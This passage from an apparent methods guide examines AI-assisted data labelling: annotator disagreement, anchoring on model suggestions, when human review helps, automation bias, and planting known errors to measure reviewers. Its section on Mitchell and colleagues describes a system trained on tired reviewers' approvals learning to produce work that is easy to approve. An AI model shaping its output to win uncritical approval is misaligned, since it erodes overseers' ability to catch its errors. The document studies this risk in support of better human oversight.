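*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise, such as annotators' mistakes, from cases in which several answers may be valid for different users. A majority vote treats both as noise. If three annotators prefer one answer and the fourth prefers the other, the vote gives the same label as if all four had agreed. *Diverging Preferences* found that the standard reward models it tested favoured one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every annotator's label. A reward model that predicted a range of opinions was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

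A small panel can agree unanimously even when people in general are split. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other. Three people chosen at random will all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and three people with similar backgrounds may agree far more often.

The choice of annotators affects the labels. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which people with a strong tendency to put themselves down marked more messages as harmful, while more rational thinkers tended to call the same messages neutral. A team labelling harmful posts should include people from the groups that the posts target and people who might post something similar without meaning harm.

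Asking one model to play several people is a poor substitute for using several annotators. In the study Kath and colleagues cite, giving GPT-3.5 a user's psychological traits improved its predictions by 1.5% to 4.4%, but could make them unstable when the traits conflicted with the message. In the study by He and colleagues, four models received profiles of the two experts, based on the experts' doctoral theses. Changing the profile altered a model's labels less than changing the model did.

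After a wide range of views has been collected, someone must still decide how to use them. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers to sensitive prompts. A model applying the Model Spec matched their judgements about 80% of the time, with the largest gaps on subjects such as politics and sexual content. OpenAI separated proposals that clarified an existing principle from those that changed one, and its own staff decided which to adopt. It concentrated on views that many participants shared, left disagreements for later work, and acknowledged that no single default would satisfy everyone. All the participants could read English, which also narrowed the range of views.

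Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria that participants in *CoVal* wrote and rated. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it. Another is that it should include the Islamic context, so no single answer can fully satisfy both.

The researchers also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt; the full set averages about 15. In a follow-up study, both versions matched the crowd's average ranking on about three-quarters of comparisons. An average ranking mostly reflects the majority, so this result doesn't show that the short version preserved minority views. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the participants' dominant perspectives. A team that needs one label per item should also keep the individual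 labels, so that others can see what the final label left out.

### The case against deferring to experts

Experts are often inconsistent. The two tutoring experts initially disagreed on 41% of the early utterances, and Sharma and colleagues' psychologists barely agreed on disputed messages. In *WhoSaidIt*, agreement (Cohen's kappa) between the original and revised gender labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Annotators in different languages had apparently followed different rules for years.

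Nakamura and colleagues found that their models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and they argue that a human label shouldn't automatically override a model's. This is a good reason not to let a single expert overrule a model without explanation. However, the people in that study deliberately worked from the codebook alone, so the result shows only that models can apply a written rule about as well as people can. It doesn't cover experts' unwritten knowledge, which made the difference in the tutoring study.

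Models can also help experts see what they have missed. They seem good at finding questions that a codebook leaves open, even when they can't answer them. Duolingo's team had GPT-4o look for patterns in up to 100 labelled sentences per language. After experts had reviewed the patterns, they extended the "adult" label to cover professional, financial and civic responsibilities. In the tutoring study, both experts, who had written the codebook themselves, gave the model's questions the top score for revealing distinctions they hadn't considered.

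Consistency alone does not make a rule good. Nakamura and colleagues note that counting a keyword is easy to repeat but usually misses part of the concept. A rule that marked posts as harmful only if they contained one of 50 listed slurs would produce almost perfect agreement but miss the vegetable insult. Choosing between a rule that is easy to apply and one that captures the concept better means deciding what the project is for.

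### Who should decide

When an item has a settled answer, the most accurate labeller should supply it, whether that is a person or a model. Job titles are a poor guide to accuracy. A teenager who uses the forum may judge its slang better than a professor of linguistics. The team should compare the labellers' accuracy again whenever it changes models, because work that needed a specialist last year may not need one now.

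Whoever is responsible for what the labels mean should decide cases the codebook doesn't cover. In a research project, that is usually the lead researcher, and on a platform it is the people who set its rules. Subject experts can explain the consequences of each option, and a model can draft the wording, but neither should quietly change the definition. The team should record the reason and date for each ruling and relabel any earlier items it affects, so that all the labels follow the same rules.

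When people differ over values, the team should first decide whether it needs a single answer. A study of public opinion can report the split, but a platform has to either remove a post or leave it up. Someone must make that choice, and the people affected should be able to find out who made it and why. The choice is still a value judgement even if it is called "expert". A psychologist can describe how an insult tends to affect people, but the people responsible for the policy should decide how much harm justifies removing a post.

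## What the review screen shows and how it changes labels

When a post reaches a person, the team must decide what to show beside it on the screen. The person might see the post alone or with the model's label, and the label might come with an explanation, a source passage or a confidence score. These choices affect the labels through anchoring, which is the tendency to move towards a suggestion one has already seen.

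### Seeing the model's label first

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring in an experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work used 200 excerpts from conversations in which New Yorkers discussed health and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus", and could give an excerpt several labels or none. Five people labelled each excerpt in each version of the experiment, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

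One group worked without suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", or answers already highlighted on the form.

The annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them, depending on the form. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the answers were pre-filled. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

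Changes this large can alter a study's conclusions. Without suggestions, annotators found the motive "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, and "getting back to normal" was four times as common. When GPT-4's suggestions were shown as text, annotators found "basing decisions on data" in 19 excerpts, and the two motives were equally common.

The experiment doesn't show whether the labels got worse. People choosing from 20 labels may overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. Duolingo's experienced annotators missed about half the cases of many attributes when they worked alone. But agreement among five people is much weaker evidence that a label is correct when all five have seen the same suggestion.

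Wang and colleagues trained a verifier to find wrong labels and tested what people should see when they relabel those items. Participants saw the text alone, the text with the model's label, or the text with the label and an explanation. According to Megagon Labs, more help made people more accurate when the model was right, but seeing a wrong label made them less accurate, and adding an explanation didn't change that harm. Overall, people labelled sentence pairs most accurately when they saw the label and explanation, but their accuracy at judging a writer's stance didn't differ significantly between the three screens.

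### Why assisted labels can't test the model

Schroeder and colleagues also used the annotators' labels as reference labels to score GPT-4. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The score on "health education and support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the model had not improved, but the reference labels had moved closer to its answers. Suppose people working alone would disagree with a model on 40 of 100 posts. If they see its labels first and accept them on 30 of those 40, its measured accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. The test is circular because the model's suggestions influenced the reference labels used to score it. Llama 3.1's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when annotators had seen its suggestions.

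Some of the rise could be genuine if the suggestions helped people find labels they would have missed. A second model whose suggestions nobody saw can serve as a check. If the assisted labels are better, the second model's score should rise too. If only the first model's score rises, anchoring is the more likely cause. The check is imperfect because models often share mistakes.

Anchoring also inflates agreement between reviewers. Studies often judge pre-labelling by how well reviewers agree, which can overstate quality when the same suggestion has influenced all of them (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025, *Bias in the Loop*).

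### Whether suggestions save time

Teams usually show people the model's labels to make the work faster. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, it took longer.

| Suggestions from GPT-4 | Seconds per excerpt |
|---|---|
| None | 54.3 |
| Text | 78.0 |
| Text marked as AI | 78.8 |
| Pre-filled answers | 66.2 |

The groups with suggestions also had to rate them after every excerpt, which may explain some of the extra time. Text suggestions took 12 seconds longer than pre-filled ones, probably because people had to read the text and then enter the labels themselves. The rating can't explain that difference, because both groups gave ratings. If the rating took about 12 seconds, pre-filled answers neither saved nor added time.

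*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) did find a time saving, in a much smaller comparison. Two annotators checked DeepSeek-V3's labels on 40 Polish texts, deciding whether each of 24 emotions and other qualities applied. Labelling took about 50% longer without the model's answers. The researchers went back to showing the answers for another 160 texts, partly because agreement had been slightly lower without them. But anchoring would also raise agreement, so the small drop doesn't show that the assisted labels were better.

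At 30 seconds per post, a saving of a third would cut one person's time on the 10,000 posts from 83 hours to 56.

### Making corrections easy

The effort it takes to reject a label also matters. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures from tables in company reports. The screen presented each figure as an AI's answer, although the researchers had prepared the answers themselves to control the errors. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type the right one.

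People who had to type a correction missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was about the same as the others' (68% against 66%). The extra typing would still be worse for a team that cares most about missed errors. A labelling screen has the same problem if accepting a label takes one click and changing it takes four. Asking people to select a label even when they agree with the model would even out the effort but make labelling somewhat slower.

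Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so each percentage is based on very few examples. The pattern is still worrying for labelling projects, because wrong labels often come from misapplying the codebook, and displaying the right rule doesn't ensure that people use it.

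The researchers tried to make participants more careful by offering some of them a bonus for being in the most accurate 10% and showing some of them three wrong figures at the start, but neither clearly improved their checking. Participants' existing attitudes mattered more. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

### Explanations and source passages

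A person checking an answer from a long document has to find the relevant part first. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of helping. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it recommended, and on average 30% of them were wrong.

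One group could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
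| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of each group's answers were wrong. The times cover only the answers that people judged correctly.

Since 70% of the answers were right, people should have accepted about 70% of them. People who saw explanations relied on the model too much and missed more than half of its errors. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups, and they trusted the model more. The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant, so a team looking only at that measure could miss the problem.

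The test's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so people had reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check. A model asked to look for errors might mislead them less often.

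People worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they also rejected more right answers. A right answer may look unsupported when three paragraphs leave out part of the evidence. All three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts. On lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than people with explanations and slightly better than people with passages, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

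### Verdicts, evidence and confidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested the parts of a model's answer separately. Crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. A fact-checking model had already searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Ten groups of workers saw different parts of this work, or none.

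The table covers the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident, the ones that routing would send to people. The model's verdict was right on 60.5% of them. "Higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from people who had no help.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
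| Search results and quotations | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% (higher) | Lower |
| All of these, with confidence | 84% (higher) | Lower |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that clearly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. A quotation can be useful even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped more when the model was right, but made people more likely to repeat its mistakes when it was wrong.

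Showing the model's confidence didn't prevent this. The scores were fairly well calibrated, and none was above 62% on these sentences, so people followed the model even though they could see its confidence was low. Showing arguments for both sides avoided the harm but didn't help, perhaps because people ignored them.

Quotations stopped clearly helping as people became more skilled. In a later round with the same pool of workers, accuracy without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including confidence, made people less accurate.

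Practice may also explain part of the gain in the study's main result. The model alone was right on 87.7% of all sentences. Sending the difficult ones to several people and taking a majority vote raised this to 89.3% when they had no help and 91.3% when they saw quotations. But the people with quotations worked later, when many had practised. In the final round, the same method reached 90.3% without any help.

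### Laying out a model's reasoning

When people have to check a model's reasoning, its layout can make errors easier to spot. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 students to check solutions to school maths problems. One group read the solutions as plain text. The other groups saw them as highlighted steps, simplified code or a diagram, with controls for moving through the solution.

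| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so the experiment barely tested whether the new formats make students reject correct solutions. A student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, better than any group's average. The results for finding the faulty step are stronger evidence, because students couldn't find it just by rejecting every solution.

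The time differences between individual formats weren't significant. The paper gives identical overall test statistics for accuracy, time and finding the faulty step, which is probably a copying mistake. The interactive formats also added a summary of the problem and colour-coded quantities, so the experiment doesn't show which feature helped. It supports breaking long calculations into steps, but provides little evidence about giving a one-sentence reason for calling a post harmful.

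### Delaying the label or hiding its source

A team can compare people's labels with a model's, without the model influencing people's first answers, by showing the model's output only after people have given their own labels. Duolingo did this for *WhoSaidIt*.

A screen like this should save the first answer permanently, because people may still change their answer to match the model's label once they see it. Keeping both answers lets the team measure independent agreement and how often people change their minds.

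Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to decide before seeing AI advice reduced their reliance on it. Duolingo didn't compare its method with any other, so nobody knows how much anchoring it prevented. The models also influenced the labels because experts had used them to help expand the rules, and because sentences were chosen for relabelling partly based on where the models' labels differed from the original ones.

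In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) hid the source of the labels instead. An expert and a language model, OLMo2-32B, separately labelled 1,615 claims from a white supremacist forum as worth fact-checking, too unimportant to check, or not factual at all. When they disagreed, a second expert saw both labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model, and could choose either one or the remaining label. This prevents a judge who distrusts AI, or trusts it too much, from choosing a label because of its source.

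The judge received 754 claims, or 47% of the total, and sided with the first expert on 78% of them and the model on 18%. The first expert and the model agreed on the other 861 claims, so the judge never saw them, and any mistakes the expert and model shared would have remained.

The final labels agreed closely (kappa was 0.80) with those from a fully human version in which three experts labelled every claim. But the first expert's labels went into both versions, and about 90% of the final labels in the version with the model were that expert's original choices. The high kappa therefore mostly shows that one expert agreed with a panel that included the same person. Using the model cut the number of human judgements from about 4,920 to 2,370. The study didn't test how the judge would have decided knowing the source of each label, so the case for hiding the source rests mainly on common sense,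 though hiding it also takes almost no effort.

### Choosing a screen for the task

People who produce reference labels for testing a model should not see that model's answers. People whose labels will be used to measure how common something is should not see model suggestions either, because suggestions can change the totals. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence of this for crowd workers doing subjective tasks. Experts may resist suggestions better, but a team shouldn't rely on that without testing it.

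Hiding the model's label is also safer for posts that routing sends to people, at least until they have given their own answer. The model is most likely to be wrong on these posts, and Wang et al. and Jain et al. both found that wrong suggestions can lower accuracy. If a third person settles disagreements, the screen should hide which label came from the model.

For facts in long documents, the best starting point is to show reviewers a few relevant passages, with the full text one click away. Two separate experiments support showing people source material without a verdict, though both used crowd workers and the benefit may fade with practice. Reviewers need the full document more often for lists and summaries. Retrieved passages add little for a short post, which already fits on the screen.

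Pre-filled labels make most sense when the model is nearly always right and a few extra errors do little harm, as in some training data for classifiers. There is little evidence that they save time, so a team should time the work with and without them before adopting them.

The team can measure anchoring at the same time by hiding the model's label on, say, 500 randomly chosen posts and showing it on the rest. If people match the model on 85% of the posts where its label is hidden and 93% of the posts where it is shown, the suggestions have moved about 8% of the labels towards the model, give or take 3 percentage points. An expert can then check whether the suggestions made the labels more accurate by labelling a random sample from each group without seeing any earlier answers.

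## When human review improves labels and when it harms them

A reviewer who corrects some of a model's mistakes will also change some labels that were right. Whether review improves a data set depends on how often the reviewer does each and on how many mistakes the model made.

### The error left after review

Suppose the model gets a share e of the labels wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors and wrongly changes a share f of the correct labels. The errors left are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

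final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this is less than e, which means that ec must be greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

e > f / (c + f)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the model's errors (c = 60%) and wrongly changes 2% of its correct labels (f = 2%). If the model mislabels 5% of 10,000 posts, the reviewer corrects 300 of the 500 errors and introduces 190 new ones, so the error rate falls to 3.9%. If the model mislabels only 2%, the same reviewer corrects 120 errors and introduces 196, so the error rate rises to about 2.8%. The reviewer breaks even when the model's error rate is about 3.2%.

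When the model is accurate, the share of correct labels that reviewers wrongly change matters much more than the share of wrong labels they fix. At a 5% error rate there are 19 correct labels for every wrong one, so a one-point rise in the first share leaves as many extra errors as a 19-point fall in the second.

Real reviewers can have an f far above 2%. The table applies the formula to Beck and colleagues' experiment with greenhouse-gas figures and Irons and colleagues' experiment with news articles. All rates are approximate.

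| What reviewers had | c | f | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of greenhouse-gas figures | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Full news article | 74% | 9% | 11% |
| Retrieved passages | 81% | 16% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 41% | 2% | 5% |

Much of the 33% comes from one confusing table. The AI's figure was correct, but people had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly. Without that table, f would be about 10% and the break-even point about 13%.

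People who saw the model's explanation caught the fewest errors, but they also rarely changed a right answer, so their break-even point is the lowest. Explanations may not be the best choice for every model, because at least 30% of the answers in these experiments were wrong, and people who see fewer errors would probably reject fewer right answers too. A team therefore has to measure c and f on its own queue.

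The break-even point also depends on counting all errors as equally bad. If people check only posts labelled harmless, and missing a harmful post is five times as bad as a false alarm, review is worthwhile when e is greater than f / (5c + f). That threshold is about 0.7% for the reviewer in the first example.

### Reviewing everything or only the uncertain items

The same formula shows why a team shouldn't have people review every label by default. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, the model was wrong on 1% of its 4,000 most confident labels, 6% of the next 3,000 and 30% of the rest. With c = 60% and f = 2% throughout, review has these results:

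| Items reviewed | Errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 1,120 |
| 3,000 most uncertain | 622 |
| 6,000 most uncertain | 570 |
| All 10,000 | 626 |

Reviewing all 10,000 items leaves slightly more errors than reviewing 3,000, because reviewers introduce more errors than they fix in the labels the model was confident about. In practice, f is probably higher on the uncertain items, which tend to be hard for people too. Review can still help there because the model makes many more mistakes on those items.

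Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this choice directly. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with a bonus for each correct answer. GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated. They used answers from 1,501 people to work out which cases to automate, then tested five arrangements on new participants. These are the main results:

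| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people seeing its probability | 74.9% |

In the last arrangement, the AI decided alone when its probability of "true" was below 33% or above 69%. Giving those cases to people made the results worse, mainly because people trusted their own judgement too much. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. On the cases left to people, seeing the AI's probability made no clear difference.

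Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement would still give people some of the cases, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide them all. This estimate assumes people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. In a radiology study, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues similarly concluded that, unless people make better use of AI advice, cases should usually go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI.

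### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. It overlaps with anchoring, but it also includes overlooking problems because the system didn't flag them.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside them. The suggestion was deliberately wrong on 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. With these rates, the formula gives a final error of about 38% for the inexperienced group and 29% for the very experienced one, compared with 30% for the suggestions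 alone.

Other studies find less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used crowd workers with little stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A crowd worker's c is therefore a poor guide to an expert's, though the mammogram results show that expertise doesn't always prevent the bias.

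**Rare errors.** People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed an average of 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the proportion in advance.

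Adding votes made this worse, because if 70% of people would miss a particular cell, a majority of three will miss it 78% of the time. The students were labelling images from scratch rather than reviewing a model's labels, but a reviewer looking for a few mistakes among thousands of correct labels has much the same problem.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users got feedback on those. Among the rest, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known-answer images also showed cancerous cells, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half did, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

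Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no helped as well. The researchers averaged nine people's probabilities and rescaled the result:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the average, q is the rescaled probability, and the known-answer images determine α and β. If both are 1, an average of 30% becomes 54%, which turns a "no" into a "yes". With 20% of the known-answer images cancerous, majority votes of nine missed 28% of the cancerous cells, while rescaled averages missed about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Most of the benefit came from rescaling the average. The researchers had also rescaled each person's answers separately, but that step alone raised individuals' miss rate to about 60%.

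People have less reason to check a model carefully when it rarely makes mistakes. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI put less effort into each résumé and made worse judgements than recruiters with a weaker one.

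Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed this kind of lapse in programming. Thirty-six people each gave six tasks to a coding agent. On two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it visibly failed an automatic check, and on two it had a defect that the check didn't catch. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, but fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

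People may have been more careful after seeing the agent fail, but not for long. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly attention fades.

**Long sessions and heavy workloads.** People also become less likely to detect a rare signal the longer they watch for it, as *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes. This effect is called the vigilance decrement, and a large queue makes it worse by lengthening the session and leaving less time for each item.

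### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

Studies often show that people do better with AI than without it. That is a good reason to give people AI if they have to make the decision anyway, but a team choosing how to label posts also needs to know how well the AI does alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments. It measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23). Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding people hurt when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

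One experiment in the collection shows both patterns. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared among studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers,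 and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is consistent with the argument for routing, though the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

Two studies are clear exceptions to the average. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone answered 71% of questions correctly, more than people did alone, but people working with it did better than either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who could pick one of the AI answers or give their own were right 81.7% of the time, while picking the best AI for each question would have scored about 75%.

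Combining separate judgements can also work better than asking one person to review a machine's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups that combined doctors and models were more accurate than either alone, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. This supports independent labelling when a team can afford it.

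### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising AI weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the cases it can't handle.

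Studies have linked long-term use of AI to lost skills and weaker critical thinking, and one found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Programmers also report approving an agent's requests without paying attention. Agents add to the problem by producing more steps than anyone can read.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers train a system on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to produce work that is easy to approve. A labelling project that trains its next model on reviewed labels could have a similar problem, because it would treat every error the reviewers missed as correct.

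Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that people need the same fading skills to assess an explanation. The third is that well-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary, which they reject because it relies on advances that nobody has demonstrated.

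The evidence for lapses of attention is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. The paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of the work it cites concerns other activities, such as flying or writing essays. Practice can improve reviewers. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51% in the second. Participants who often used AI agents did no worse than the others, but the study had only 36 participants and could easily have missed a difference.

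Labelling errors are also easier to reverse than errors in many agent tasks. A team can find and correct a wrong label weeks later, but it may not be able to recover a deleted database. When the model's error rate is below the break-even point, removing people from routine review improves the labels. There is still good reason to keep some people labelling from scratch, because someone has to be able to judge the difficult cases and write the reference labels.

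### Measuring the reviewers

The most direct way to measure c and f is to plant items with known answers in the review queue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, which they call canaries. A team can do it as follows:

1. Collect items whose labels experts have already agreed on. Real mistakes from the pilot make the best planted errors, because invented ones may be too easy to spot.
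2. Mix them into each reviewer's normal queue, along with known items that the model labelled correctly. Tell reviewers that the queue contains tests, but not which items they are.
3. For each reviewer, record the share of planted errors corrected (c) and the share of correct labels changed (f).
4. Put the expert labels back before using the data.

Small tests measure c and f only roughly. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 39% to 78%. With 60 of 100, it narrows to 50% to 69%. To measure f, the team needs an even larger set of correct labels. If a reviewer changes 10 of 500 correct labels, f is 2%, but the interval runs from 1.1% to 3.6%. With c at 60%, the break-even error rate could then be from about 2% to 6%. A small project may have to pool its reviewers' results, which can hide one careless reviewer.

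Planting errors also changes how people review. The DiagnosUs experiment suggests that reviewers who see more errors are likely to catch more of them but also to reject more correct labels. The rates measured during planting are therefore a poor guide to how people review after it stops. A team should keep the rate of planted errors close to the real error rate, unless it wants to make reviewers more suspicious and has checked that the rise in f is worth it.

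**Override rates.** The override rate is the share of labels a reviewer changes. It is easy to record, but a fall in the rate can mean either a tired reviewer or a better model. With e = 5%, c = 60% and f = 2%, a reviewer changes 490 of 10,000 labels. That number drops to 340 if the reviewer's c falls to 30%, and to 345 if the model's error rate halves instead. Teams with a low rate can still do well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, only 7.7% of final answers differed from both of the AI answers on offer, and the teams did well. A sudden change in the rate is a reason to plant more errors and find out what caused it.

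**Time per item.** Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But Beck and colleagues found no correlation between total time and accuracy. When they adjusted for other differences between people, slower workers were more accurate but also rejected more correct answers. Time is most useful for comparing a reviewer's pace with their usual pace on items of similar length.

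A tired reviewer may slow down or speed up. Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya's labelling tool suggests a break when someone takes more than five times as long as usual on an item, so it would miss a tired reviewer who has started accepting everything within two seconds.

Any of these measures can stop working if reviewers' pay depends on it, because reviewers can leave a page open to look careful or change a few labels to look alert. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance. A team should tell reviewers what it records and use the results to decide when they need breaks or retraining.

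Reviewers can rotate between checking the model's labels and labelling new items without its help, which gives them variety and maintains their skills. This idea is based more on common sense than on experiments with labellers. The team should record results for the two tasks separately, because someone who labels well alone may still accept the model's mistakes, and combined results can hide this.

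No single limit on the length of a review session suits every task, so the team should compare how many planted errors reviewers catch early and late in a session. Suppose reviewers together catch 45 of 60 in the first hour and 30 of 60 in the third. That drop is too large to be due to chance, and two hours would be a sensible limit. If there are more posts than people can review in that time, the team should accept the labels with the highest model confidence without review. A limit won't stop people from rushing to finish early, so the team still has to monitor their time per item.

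Even a reviewer who catches every planted error may miss new kinds of mistake, such as the vegetable insult, because the team can plant only errors it already knows about. A random audit of the finished labels might find these new mistakes, provided the auditors know the forum's slang.

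## Checking the finished labels and correcting estimates

To measure how many high-confidence errors remain among the labels nobody checked, people have to label an audit sample, which is a set of items drawn at random regardless of the model's confidence. Routing and planted errors cannot provide this measurement.

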